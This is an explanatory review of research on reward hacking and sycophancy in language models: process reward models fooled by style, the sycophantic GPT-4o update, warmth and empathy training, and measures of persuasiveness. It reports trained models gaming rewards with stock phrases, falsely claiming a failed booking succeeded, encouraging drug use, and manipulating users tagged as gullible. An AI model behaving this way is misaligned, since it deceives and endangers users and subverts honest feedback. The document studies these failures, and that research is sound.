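Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether tone matters less when the reward is for correct reasoning. Their study, *Reward Under Attack*, from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, examined process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They trained a small policy on problems from a hard mathematics competition, with one of these models as the only source of reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the policy never solved more than 3 to 4 percent of the problems.

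To find out what the policy had learned, they took its solutions to new problems and rephrased them without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43 percent, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. The other 57 percent remained, but it can hardly reflect correct reasoning, because the policy still solved almost nothing.

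The 43 percent figure comes from one reward model, Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter version, and one weak policy on problems it had little chance of solving. With a reward model from Qwen, training collapsed. The policy answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which received a perfect reward because it contains no mistake.

Rephrasing existing solutions had changed the scores of two larger process reward models by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, which was little sign that style affected the reward. The comparison isn't exact, because the Skywork model in that test had 7 billion parameters and was harder to fool in other experiments. Still, to check whether style is driving a reward, developers should rephrase the trained policy's output as well as text that existed before training.

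### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong, so it changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

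The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable replies, so the new reward probably encouraged sycophancy too. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and the replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

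The update generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and A/B results than to the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

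The A/B test was a weak check on this reward. Its metrics included thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it partly measured the user approval that the model had just been trained to earn. The testers, who used a different method, did notice a problem. OpenAI has since said that it will consider blocking a release over a model's personality, even when A/B tests look good.

Ratings from users, such as those collected by a thumbs-up button, may also be more biased than ratings from hired annotators. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because that person holds the misconceptions expressed in the message.

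### Training on simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of training a model with users' approval as the only reward. Simulated users, mostly played by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rated the replies of another copy of that model. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, kept the best- and worst-rated ones, and trained the model to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst.

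The conversations covered four situations. Some users wanted support for a harmful plan, some were undecided about a risky choice, some asked political questions and some wanted help with a booking. The original model behaved well in nearly all of them. Within a few rounds, the trained one had learned to do whatever raised its ratings:

- It told a chef with a history of addiction that a small dose of heroin was a great idea before a critic's visit.
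- It told a transplant patient that skipping a dose of medication probably wouldn't matter.
- It announced that it had booked a restaurant table after the booking system had returned an error, which the user couldn't see.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward such behavior, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real people would reward it. But it shows that a model learns through training to exploit the weakness if one exists, even after earlier safety training.

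In the next experiment, most users were sensible and only 2 percent still rewarded harmful encouragement. A note in the model's memory described each user's character, and the model learned to treat the two groups differently. When a man called Mateo confessed to shouting at his staff and his wife, and the note described him as independent, the model praised him for recognizing the harm. When the note described him as gullible, the model told him that his family and staff were weak and that he should assert his dominance. This difference would barely change an average over all users. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of each group, the model could also learn to tell them apart from subtler cues, though sometimes less accurately.

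Mixing in standard safety data, even as three quarters of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Removing harmful conversations with an LLM judge before training helped in some situations. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed much of the problem, and when 2 percent of users were exploitable, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original.

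Some evidence suggests that real users reward unhealthy replies too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations flagged by a classifier as potentially disempowering to the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

### The Llama 4 entry on LMArena

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks chatbots by having visitors compare two anonymous replies and vote for one. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When Meta released the official version, users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies of the experimental one. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize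 for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules.

Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the ordinary version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Charm may not explain the whole difference, because the two versions may have differed in other ways as well. Style control, which LMSYS (2024), the group behind the arena, had introduced the year before, gives a better estimate of how much style mattered. It adds length and formatting to the statistical model that turns votes into rankings, so that a chatbot gets less credit for wins that these features predict. With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Style helped it, but much of its lead over the ordinary version must have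 come from something that the measures of length and formatting didn't capture.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues tested whether tone affected a chatbot ranking. They had a language model sort replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and added tone and the number of emojis to the ranking's controls. With these controls, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral style, rose. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

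The 64 percent probably overstates the effect of tone, because cheerful replies may also be longer or better. In the model with all the controls, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. The coefficient for emojis was about zero, so Maverick's emojis, though perhaps the most visible part of its style, may not have won it many votes. Chen, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that votes alone can't separate a pleasant tone from the quality that may come with it.

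### When a liked tone deserves a reward

People may enjoy friendly, well-organized answers. If they do, a reward model that scores those answers higher has measured a real preference. LMSYS accepted this when it introduced style control, writing that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". The human votes for lists also support this view.

Trying to remove every such preference also creates some new errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples in which the reply with the unwanted feature always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the models hadn't been overrating. Some of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had overcorrected for length and were more likely to choose a wrong answer over a correct one if the correct one was wordy.

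Raters who can't check an answer may choose a confident reply because it sounds as though the writer knows the subject. They want a correct answer and are using tone as a clue, so they would presumably switch if they learned the answer was wrong. A rater who likes bullet points would still like them after learning the same thing. A developer could separate the two kinds of preference by telling some raters which answers are correct and checking which preferences remain. There is little reason to reward the preferences that disappear, because those raters wanted correct answers rather than a confident tone.

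Even a lasting preference justifies only a limited reward. If 55 percent of people like a chattier style, a model that uses it 88 percent of the time is serving the other 45 percent badly. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI noted that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users and promised them more control over it. A developer can also limit how much a pleasant tone raises the reward. For the chatbot that kept saying goodbye, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests pursuing "love" reactions only if replies also score well for helpfulness. The chatbot could still say goodbye to someone who was leaving, but it would get no extra reward for saying it to someone in the middle of a question.

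## Training directly on warmth and emotion scores

General reward models favor a pleasant tone as a side effect of learning which replies people choose. Some developers reward tone deliberately, with a score for warmth, empathy or mood. Training can raise these scores a great deal, but it is less clear how much of the improvement real people experience and whether the model becomes less accurate.

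### A simulated user's mood as the reward

*RLVER*, a Tencent project published at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, uses the mood of a simulated user as the reward. The simulated users come from SAGE, an earlier system for evaluating how well language models give emotional support. For each conversation, a language model receives a persona, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention, and plays that person. The conversation then runs as follows:

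1. The simulated user opens with a problem.
2. The policy replies.
3. The simulator writes out how the person would react to the reply, and updates a mood score between 0 and 100.
4. The simulator writes the person's next message to fit the new mood, the persona and the goal.
5. The exchange continues until the person reaches the emotional goal, the mood falls to 0 or the conversation reaches ten turns.
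6. The final mood, divided by 100, becomes the reward.

In an invented example, a student asks for a faster way to revise. Her hidden intention, which the policy can't access, is to hear that failing one exam hasn't ruined her father's opinion of her. A study timetable lowers her mood score from 40 to 30, and a question about who will see her results raises it to 55. The conversation ends with the score at 80, so the reward is 0.80.

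The researchers wrote 500 scenarios and trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on the Sentient Benchmark, SAGE's own test, rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4. The share of Qwen's conversations that ended with the mood below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent. The trained model lost little elsewhere, and its score on a set of math problems fell from 77.8 to 76.6.

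The full title of *RLVER* calls these rewards "verifiable", a word that usually has a stricter meaning. In math training, a program can compare the answer with a correct one, but an imaginary student has no correct mood. *RLVER* uses the word because it treats the score as deterministic and because the simulator derives each change of mood through written reasoning about the persona, the conversation and the goal. A developer can therefore read why the mood fell, and should get the same number on a second run. This makes the score transparent and reliable, but doesn't establish that a real person would have felt the same way.

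For validity, *RLVER* relies on a finding that SAGE's mood score correlates strongly with empathy ratings of single replies and with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how understood and accepted a person feels in a relationship. This is convergent evidence for using the score to evaluate models, but the correlation could weaken once a policy has been trained over thousands of conversations to raise the score.

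The headline result can't rule this out, because the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in training and in the test. A policy that had learned the habits of DeepSeek-V3's imaginary people would do as well as one that had learned to comfort anyone. Three other results give some idea of how far the gain carries over:

- In casual conversation, which the training scenarios didn't cover, the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, though Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 83.3.
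- With a stricter simulator, whose users were more reserved and accepted 33.1 percent of the policy's approaches instead of 52.4 percent, the trained model scored 59.6 instead of 79.2. The original model has no published score on this version, and it might also have dropped.
- On EQ-Bench3, which has a different judge, PERM's comparison found a gain of less than two points.

The policy's score rose sixfold on the Sentient Benchmark but only slightly on EQ-Bench3, although both test emotional intelligence. This suggests that much of what the policy learned was specific to its simulator. The two gains can't be compared point for point, however, because EQ-Bench3 may separate models less sharply.

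### What the policy learned to say

The researchers trained some versions to write out their reasoning before each reply and others to reply directly. The versions that replied directly tended to settle into safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone".

| Version | Sentient Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Original model | 13.3 |
| PPO, direct reply | 61.7 |
| GRPO, direct reply | 68.3 |
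| GRPO, reasoning first | 72.0 |
| PPO, reasoning first | 79.2 |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. The direct versions gained about 50 points despite their stock phrases, so the simulated users evidently rewarded generic reassurance fairly well. Reasoning helped further, but the comparison is confounded because the prompt for the direct versions also told the model that friendly replies are usually brief and casual, which could have encouraged short reassurances by itself.

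*RLVER* describes the overall change as a move from solving problems to genuine empathy, and some of the evidence supports an improvement in skill. Early in training, the best version's outputs were shorter than those of the version without reasoning, so it wasn't simply writing more. It still rarely gave advice, but its advice began to raise the simulated user's mood instead of lowering it, which suggests better timing.

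Other evidence is equally consistent with performed empathy. Praise became much more common, as did tactics labeled "deep empathy", which include agreeing with the person by disclosing something about oneself and telling a story from the supporter's own life. A chatbot has no such life, so it would have to invent the story, and it would be rewarded for doing so if the story improved the simulated user's mood score. DeepSeek-V3 also did the labeling, so the same model played the users, scored their moods and classified the replies.

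Training on the stricter simulator, an obvious remedy for a judge that is too easily pleased, made things worse. On the ordinary benchmark, the reasoning version scored 66.4 and the direct version only 19.8. Even on the strict benchmark, models trained with strict users did worse than those trained with ordinary ones. The researchers argue that reserved users gave a weak model too little feedback to discover what works. If nearly every attempt leaves the simulated user in a bad mood, reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from.

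In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a single score doesn't show why a reply failed, so they try to get more information out of each conversation. Their method picks out the turns that changed how the simulated user's emotions developed, converts the user's reactions into written criticism, and trains the policy on both the criticism and the score. It led to better outcomes than other reinforcement learning methods on two benchmarks. However, the criticism still comes from a simulated user, so the policy learns more about the simulator whether or not the simulator is realistic.

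### Users who push back

SAGE's simulated users are mostly cooperative and honest about how they feel. *Can You Break RLVER?* (Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the trained models on simulated users who aren't. Its Adversarial Empathy Benchmark penalizes formulaic replies and has six kinds of difficult conversation, in which users may, for example, deny what happened earlier, escalate, or press for unconditional validation. The researchers ran 480 conversations across eight conditions, using two RLVER models and two untrained ones, each with and without a reasoning step.

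The PPO version that reasons first ended with an average score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. None of its conversations collapsed, and it detected the user's hidden intention 47 percent more often. This is fairly good evidence that it had learned more than a few soothing phrases, because those alone should have failed here.

The benchmark also measures how well a model tracks the user's emotional state, separately from how much it improves that state. The trained model was much better than the untrained one at making simulated users feel better, but the two didn't differ significantly on tracking (*p* = 0.650).

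A nonsignificant result with about 60 conversations per condition doesn't prove that tracking stayed the same, and the measure covers only tracking that shows in the output. Deeraj S K and colleagues limit the finding to this family of simulators and say it isn't evidence about internal understanding. The untrained model's 0.761 is also oddly high for a hard test, given that a model of the same family and size scored 13.3 out of 100 on the Sentient Benchmark. The difficult simulated users may have been easier to please than the cooperative ones.

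### Emotion recognizers as rewards for synthetic speech

Synthetic speech allows a more direct check, because developers can play the output to people and ask what they hear. A common reward is a speech-emotion recognizer's confidence that a recording expresses the intended emotion, such as anger.

*RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied a method called DiffRO, which calculates how each small change in the voice model's output would alter the emotion recognizer's score and adjusts the model accordingly. This trains the model very efficiently, but it also finds the recognizer's mistakes very efficiently. The voice model learned to add mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants such as "p" and "t", which the recognizer scored as emotion.

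Twenty native speakers of Mandarin then rated 50 sentences from each system on scales from 1 to 5.

| Voice model | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original CosyVoice2 | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Trained to imitate emotional recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Trained on the recognizer's score (DiffRO) | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Trained on a sturdier recognizer's score | 3.78 | 3.81 |

The recognizer's score was a useful reward in one respect, because listeners also found the voice more expressive than the one trained by imitation. Naturalness was 0.11 lower for the voice trained on the score. Wang and colleagues call this drop substantial, but the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, so the ratings alone are modest evidence of harm. The clicks are better evidence, because they are clearly not an expression of anger.

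The more robust recognizer in the last row was trained further on 10,000 recordings with human labels. Wang and colleagues softened the labels to keep the recognizer from becoming overconfident, spliced pieces of recordings into one another, and added small distortions chosen to mislead it. Its accuracy rose from 64.4 to 81.7 percent on one set of Mandarin recordings and from 66 to 68 percent on English recordings. Listeners preferred the resulting voice on both scales. The better recognizer therefore reduced the exploitation, at least for one male speaker, five emotions and this amount of training.

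*HPRO* (2026) reports a worse failure, in which training raises models' emotion scores but makes their words hard to understand. Its remedy is to use a speech recognizer to supervise the part of the signal that carries the words and an emotion recognizer to supervise the part that carries the style. This division is hard to reproduce in text, because the words of a condolence carry both its content and its tone.

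### Whether warmth makes a model less accurate

*RLVER*'s checks of math, coding and instruction-following don't involve users who are sad and mistaken. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this case in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, and found both effects named in the title. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, rather than a reward, so their results bear on warmth rewards only indirectly.

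The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewrites and tracked the models' progress with SocioT Warmth, the metric that seems to favor short texts. The warm models wrote shorter replies (734 characters on average instead of 877), which may have raised their scores. But human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer, so the change in tone was real.

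The researchers asked each model questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, and compared its errors before and after the training. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for task and model, the average increase was 7.43 points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), quotes a warm model's answer to whether Hitler died in Berlin. The model invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that declassified documents support the idea that he escaped to Argentina.

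The abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, much more than the average of 7.43. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the detailed results in the preprint may. They list the gap for each model under 18 conditions, which combine different moods, relationships and stakes with or without a wrong suggestion. The table shows three of these conditions.

| Model | Extra errors, plain question | Extra errors, sad user | Extra errors, sad user who suggests a wrong answer |
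|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

Across all the conditions, the gaps range from 0.25 to 27.54 points. Roughly a third are 10 points or more, and nearly all of those belong to Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, so the abstract's range seems to describe the worse combinations of model and condition, not the typical one. The average for sad users also obscures differences between models. Sadness made the gap much larger for three of them, but GPT-4o and Mistral-Small had smaller gaps with sad users than with plain questions.

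Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and math, though Llama-8B scored 8.6 points lower on one. They also refused harmful requests about as often. After adjusting for reply length, a gap of 6.99 points remained. Instructing three of the models to be warm, without training them, had weaker and less consistent effects, and Llama-70B became 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions.

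For their most important check, they trained cold versions of three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved, with changes in error rate ranging from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. If training on these conversations reduced accuracy regardless of tone, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

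Ibrahim, the lead researcher, doesn't conclude that chatbots should be colder, and told PsyPost that "warmth is bad" is not the lesson of the study (*Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*).

### The no-tone control

Shi and colleagues argue that the original study lacked a simpler comparison with a model trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and made three versions: one with the original replies ("no-tone"), one with warm rewrites, and one with replies in a tone suited to each request. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version.

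The no-tone models got worse too. On a set of math word problems, a DeepSeek model's share of correct answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55 after training on the original replies and to 0.59 after training on the warm ones. Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 0.74 to 0.65 after training on either set. Across three models and ten tests, excluding empathy, the warm version scored higher than the no-tone version in 16 of 30 cases, lower in 11 and the same in 3. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the decline comes from distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations differ from the tasks in the tests.

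Each control isolates something different.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and cold rewrites (Ibrahim and colleagues) | The conversations, and the fact of rewriting | Tone, pushed in opposite directions | Cold models made fewer errors |
| Warm rewrites and original replies (Shi and colleagues) | The conversations | Tone, and anything else that rewriting changed | No consistent difference |
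| Warm and task-matched replies (Shi and colleagues) | The users' questions | Whether the tone depends on the task | Less belief honesty with uniform warmth |

Comparison with the cold control can't show whether warmth reduces accuracy or coldness improves it. Direct, concise answers may improve accuracy enough to hide any damage from training on the conversations themselves. The no-tone control avoids this problem, but it uses the original replies, while the warm replies were rewritten. If rewriting also fixed mistakes or unclear passages, that benefit could have offset real harm from warmth. A neutral paraphrase by the same rewriting model would be a better control than either.

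The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the original study, warmth training barely raised the error rate of Llama-8B, the only model both teams trained, on plain questions, but raised it by 13 points when the user was sad. The no-tone comparison used only questions without added emotion, so it left out the condition in which warmth had raised this model's error rate the most.

It was also a poor test of sycophancy. The untrained models already gave the answer that matched the user's stated opinion about 94 to 96 percent of the time, which left little room for warmth to increase that rate. And the questions concerned politics, philosophy and research opinions, where agreeing with the user isn't necessarily an error.

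### Matching the tone to the task

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. In one version, every answer was warm. In the other, the answers were direct about math, logic and law, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine and safety, and warm only in emotional support, which made up 16.7 percent of the examples.

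Both versions did much less damage than the large set of conversations. Llama's math score fell by only 0.01 with the warm replies, compared with 0.14 after no-tone training on the larger set. This supports the argument about distribution shift, though the sets differ in size and who wrote the replies as well as in content.

The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence that warmth has a downside. The table shows belief honesty scores on MASK questions, where higher is better.

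| Model | Before training | Uniformly warm | Task-matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, and each scored higher with the task-matched tone. The experiment had no version trained without either tone, so training in general could have caused the drop from the starting score. It can't explain the difference between the last two columns, because both versions answered the same questions. The task-matched tone also lowered some other scores, including Llama's coding score by 0.11 and Qwen's safety score by 0.08.

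Shi and colleagues then added emotional sentences to factual questions to see whether the models in this second experiment would perform worse, as the original study predicts. On trivia, the added emotion lowered the warm Llama's score by 0.05 and the untrained Llama's by 0.04, so warmth hardly increased the model's sensitivity to emotion. Medical reasoning scores fell in five of six models. The untrained Llama's fell from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because it sometimes sent people to crisis services instead of answering. Honesty scores rose in all six, but this is harder to interpret because MASK doesn't penalize evasion. A model that responds to the user's despair and neglects a request for a false article about the moon landing would look more honest.

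### One experiment with an empathy reward

Most of this dispute concerns imitation, but Shi and colleagues also ran one experiment with reinforcement learning, using PERM's training recipe on Qwen2.5-7B. A small LLM judge supplied PERM's three empathy grades and a less important score for general quality. That score included an accuracy rating, but the judge had no reference answers to check against.

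After 500 steps, the empathy score on a set of counseling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Factual recall fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and belief honesty from 0.26 to 0.20. Most other scores changed little, and medical knowledge and coding improved slightly.

The drop in recall is better supported than the drop in honesty. The recall test has 500 questions, so a fall of 0.06 is about 30 answers, or roughly twice the standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so the same fall is seven or eight answers, close to what chance could produce. The experiment used one model and one run, and the researchers call it preliminary. It also lacks the kind of control they asked of the original study. A policy trained on the same prompts with a reward unrelated to empathy, such as clarity, might have lost as much recall.

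The evidence therefore suggests that training a model to be uniformly warm can make it less accurate or less honest. The size of the effect depends on the model, the training data and what the user says. Researchers have not resolved how much of the effect comes from the warm tone, and they have hardly studied this question for training with a reward. One experiment could answer much of this question by training versions of a model on original, paraphrased, warm and cold replies to the same conversations, training another version with a warmth reward, and testing them all on users who are sad, mistaken or both.

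### Training data that separates warmth from compliance

If warmth does reduce accuracy, it is probably because the two conflict in the text that models learn from. People who want to be kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns to write like a kind person may learn to do the same. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

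Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried something similar for safety. They rewrote training conversations so that the user was low in agreeableness (blunt, skeptical and resistant to pressure) and the assistant was warm and calming. The model then learned from examples of warm replies that didn't simply go along with the user.

The first comparison used existing sets of conversations. On a benchmark of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B complied 40 percent of the time before any training, 75 percent after training on a popular collection of empathetic dialogues, and 36 percent after training on conversations with disagreeable users. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance fell from 94.3 to 51.3 percent after training on the conversations with disagreeable users.

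A second experiment separated the two halves of the rewrite, using the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations as the accuracy studies. Rewriting only the users' messages made the models safer but no warmer. Rewriting both sides made all four models safer and warmer than before training. Ordinary warm rewrites instead raised compliance with harmful requests in two of the four. In the *Nature* study, warm models refused harmful requests as often as before. The results may differ because the two teams used different benchmarks and mostly different models.

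Cheung and Yang's second safety test counts any reply without a typical refusal phrase as harmful, so it could reward a model for learning those phrases. In their example of a warm refusal, a user asks for the best way to torture someone. The model apologizes, says it isn't sure what the user means, and offers to help if the user will explain further. This isn't really a refusal, though it is much better than the reply from the ordinary warm model, which named methods of torture and promised to be there "every step of the way".

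Cheung and Yang also chose low agreeableness after a pilot that compared ten personality profiles on one of the same models and benchmarks, but the results held for the three models outside the pilot. They didn't test whether the models corrected false beliefs. Scores on a general knowledge test fell modestly.

A developer who trains on a warmth reward could borrow the idea by simulating users who are hostile or wrong, but would also have to change the reward. If a simulated user's mood fell at every correction, the policy would learn to stop correcting, no matter how disagreeable the persona was. The developer could reward the final mood only in conversations where the policy had corrected the mistake.

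## Persuasiveness: measuring it and training on it

Persuasiveness is a message's power to change what its audience believes or does. Unlike warmth, it has a natural criterion, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after reading something, or observe what they do afterward. Collecting these outcomes is slow and expensive, so developers mostly train on cheaper scores that only approximate them.

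### Four measures with one name

Suppose a charity has two leaflets that urge people to test their smoke alarms. It could compare them in four ways.

| Measure | What the charity records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness | Readers, or an LLM judge, say which leaflet is more convincing | Whether it convinced anyone |
| A simulated listener's belief | A language model plays a resident and reports its view before and after reading | Whether residents react as the model does |
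| A real person's change of belief | Residents report their views before and after, and a control group reads something unrelated | Whether the change lasts or leads to anything |
| Behavior | How many residents test their alarms within a month | Why they did it |

The control group matters because people's answers change even without persuasion. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants' beliefs changed by an average of 15.8 points after they talked to a chatbot. This average uses absolute changes, so it includes movement away from the chatbot's position as well as toward it.

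Measuring belief usually leads to the same choice of message as measuring behavior. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* drew on 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether the outcome was attitudes, intentions or behavior. A charity that can't inspect residents' alarms can therefore choose a leaflet by its effect on their attitudes, though ratings of its persuasiveness are a much poorer guide.

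### Why ratings can pick the wrong message

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages for which researchers had both persuasiveness ratings and a measure of actual effect. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58 percent of them, which O'Keefe found was not significantly different from chance. The margin of error on 151 comparisons is about 8 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 50 to 66 percent.

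An earlier meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, seems to disagree. It found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes across 40 results, and presented this as support for using ratings to prepare campaigns. O'Keefe later pointed out that both findings can be right because they address different questions. The correlation compares people, showing that those who rate a message highly also tend to hold the attitude it promotes, whereas the charity needs to compare messages. In this invented example, three people read each leaflet.

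| Leaflet | Readers' ratings | The same readers' change in belief | Average rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 6, 3 | 8, 5, 2 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 8, 5, 2 | 9, 6, 3 | 5 | 6 |

Across the six readers, ratings and changes in belief correlate at 0.92, because some people respond well to any leaflet. But the higher-rated leaflet changed beliefs less.

Reinforcement learning resembles the charity's case because it compares several replies to the same prompt. A developer validating a persuasiveness judge should therefore report how often it picks the more effective of two messages, even if they also report a correlation across readers.

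### How LLM judges compare with raters

People who rate persuasiveness barely agree with one another. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), crowdworkers' agreement on which of two debaters was more persuasive had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.188, though pooling their votes produced a stable ranking of the 22 debaters. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people picked the same argument 56 percent of the time.

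LLM judges do fairly well by this low standard. The judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the human majority 72 percent of the time, though a majority is easier to match than one person. In a fairer test, the researchers took one person out of the pool and compared how often that person and the judge each agreed with the remaining people. The judge agreed at least as often as the person did in 84 percent of comparisons. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), GPT-4o matched 77 percent of human verdicts on which of two written justifications was more convincing.

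So an LLM judge can probably stand in for a human rater. If so, O'Keefe's result applies to the judge too, because the ratings it reproduces are a poor guide to which message works. Some developers use these judges in training anyway. In *PersuaRL*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used a five-part reward to train a system to sell motor insurance. One part is an LLM judge's score for persuasiveness, negotiation and engagement. The other four reward a suitable sales strategy, attention to the customer's intent, relevance and avoiding repetition.

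### Whether simulated listeners change their minds like people

Simulating a listener produces a stated belief, which seems closer to the real outcome than a rating. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight language models on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark to any reply that changes it. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Each model played the poster and labeled each reply separately by whether it had changed the poster's view.

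The models were right 54 to 59 percent of the time (kappa 0.079 to 0.178), compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three-quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade the real poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected more than 60 percent of those that had succeeded.

The test is hard. Whether a reply convinces one particular stranger depends on much that isn't in the text, and human readers asked to guess would surely make many mistakes too. But the models' errors also followed a pattern:

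- Replies that brought in new vocabulary did better with people and worse with the models, which favored replies close to the original post.
- Assertive wording helped with people and made no measurable difference to the models.
- Words like "we" and "our" made the models less likely to accept a reply and had no clear effect on people.
- The models gave emotional appeals too little weight and signs of credibility too much.

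A simulated listener that is too easy or too hard to convince does limited harm in group-based training, because that training uses only the differences between replies' scores. These patterns do more harm, because a policy trained on such a listener would learn to stay close to what the user already said, even though a new argument would persuade a person more. Adding more simulated listeners might not help much, since Chen, Chen and Li found that the eight models agreed with one another much more than with people.

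### Ability and willingness

Automated tests of persuasiveness also rank the same models differently. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests on the same 15 models, with tasks ranging from improving a persuasive text to playing a con artist who asks a simulated person for donations. Eight of the tests gave consistent results when repeated on different items, yet their rankings correlated at only 0.25 on average. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

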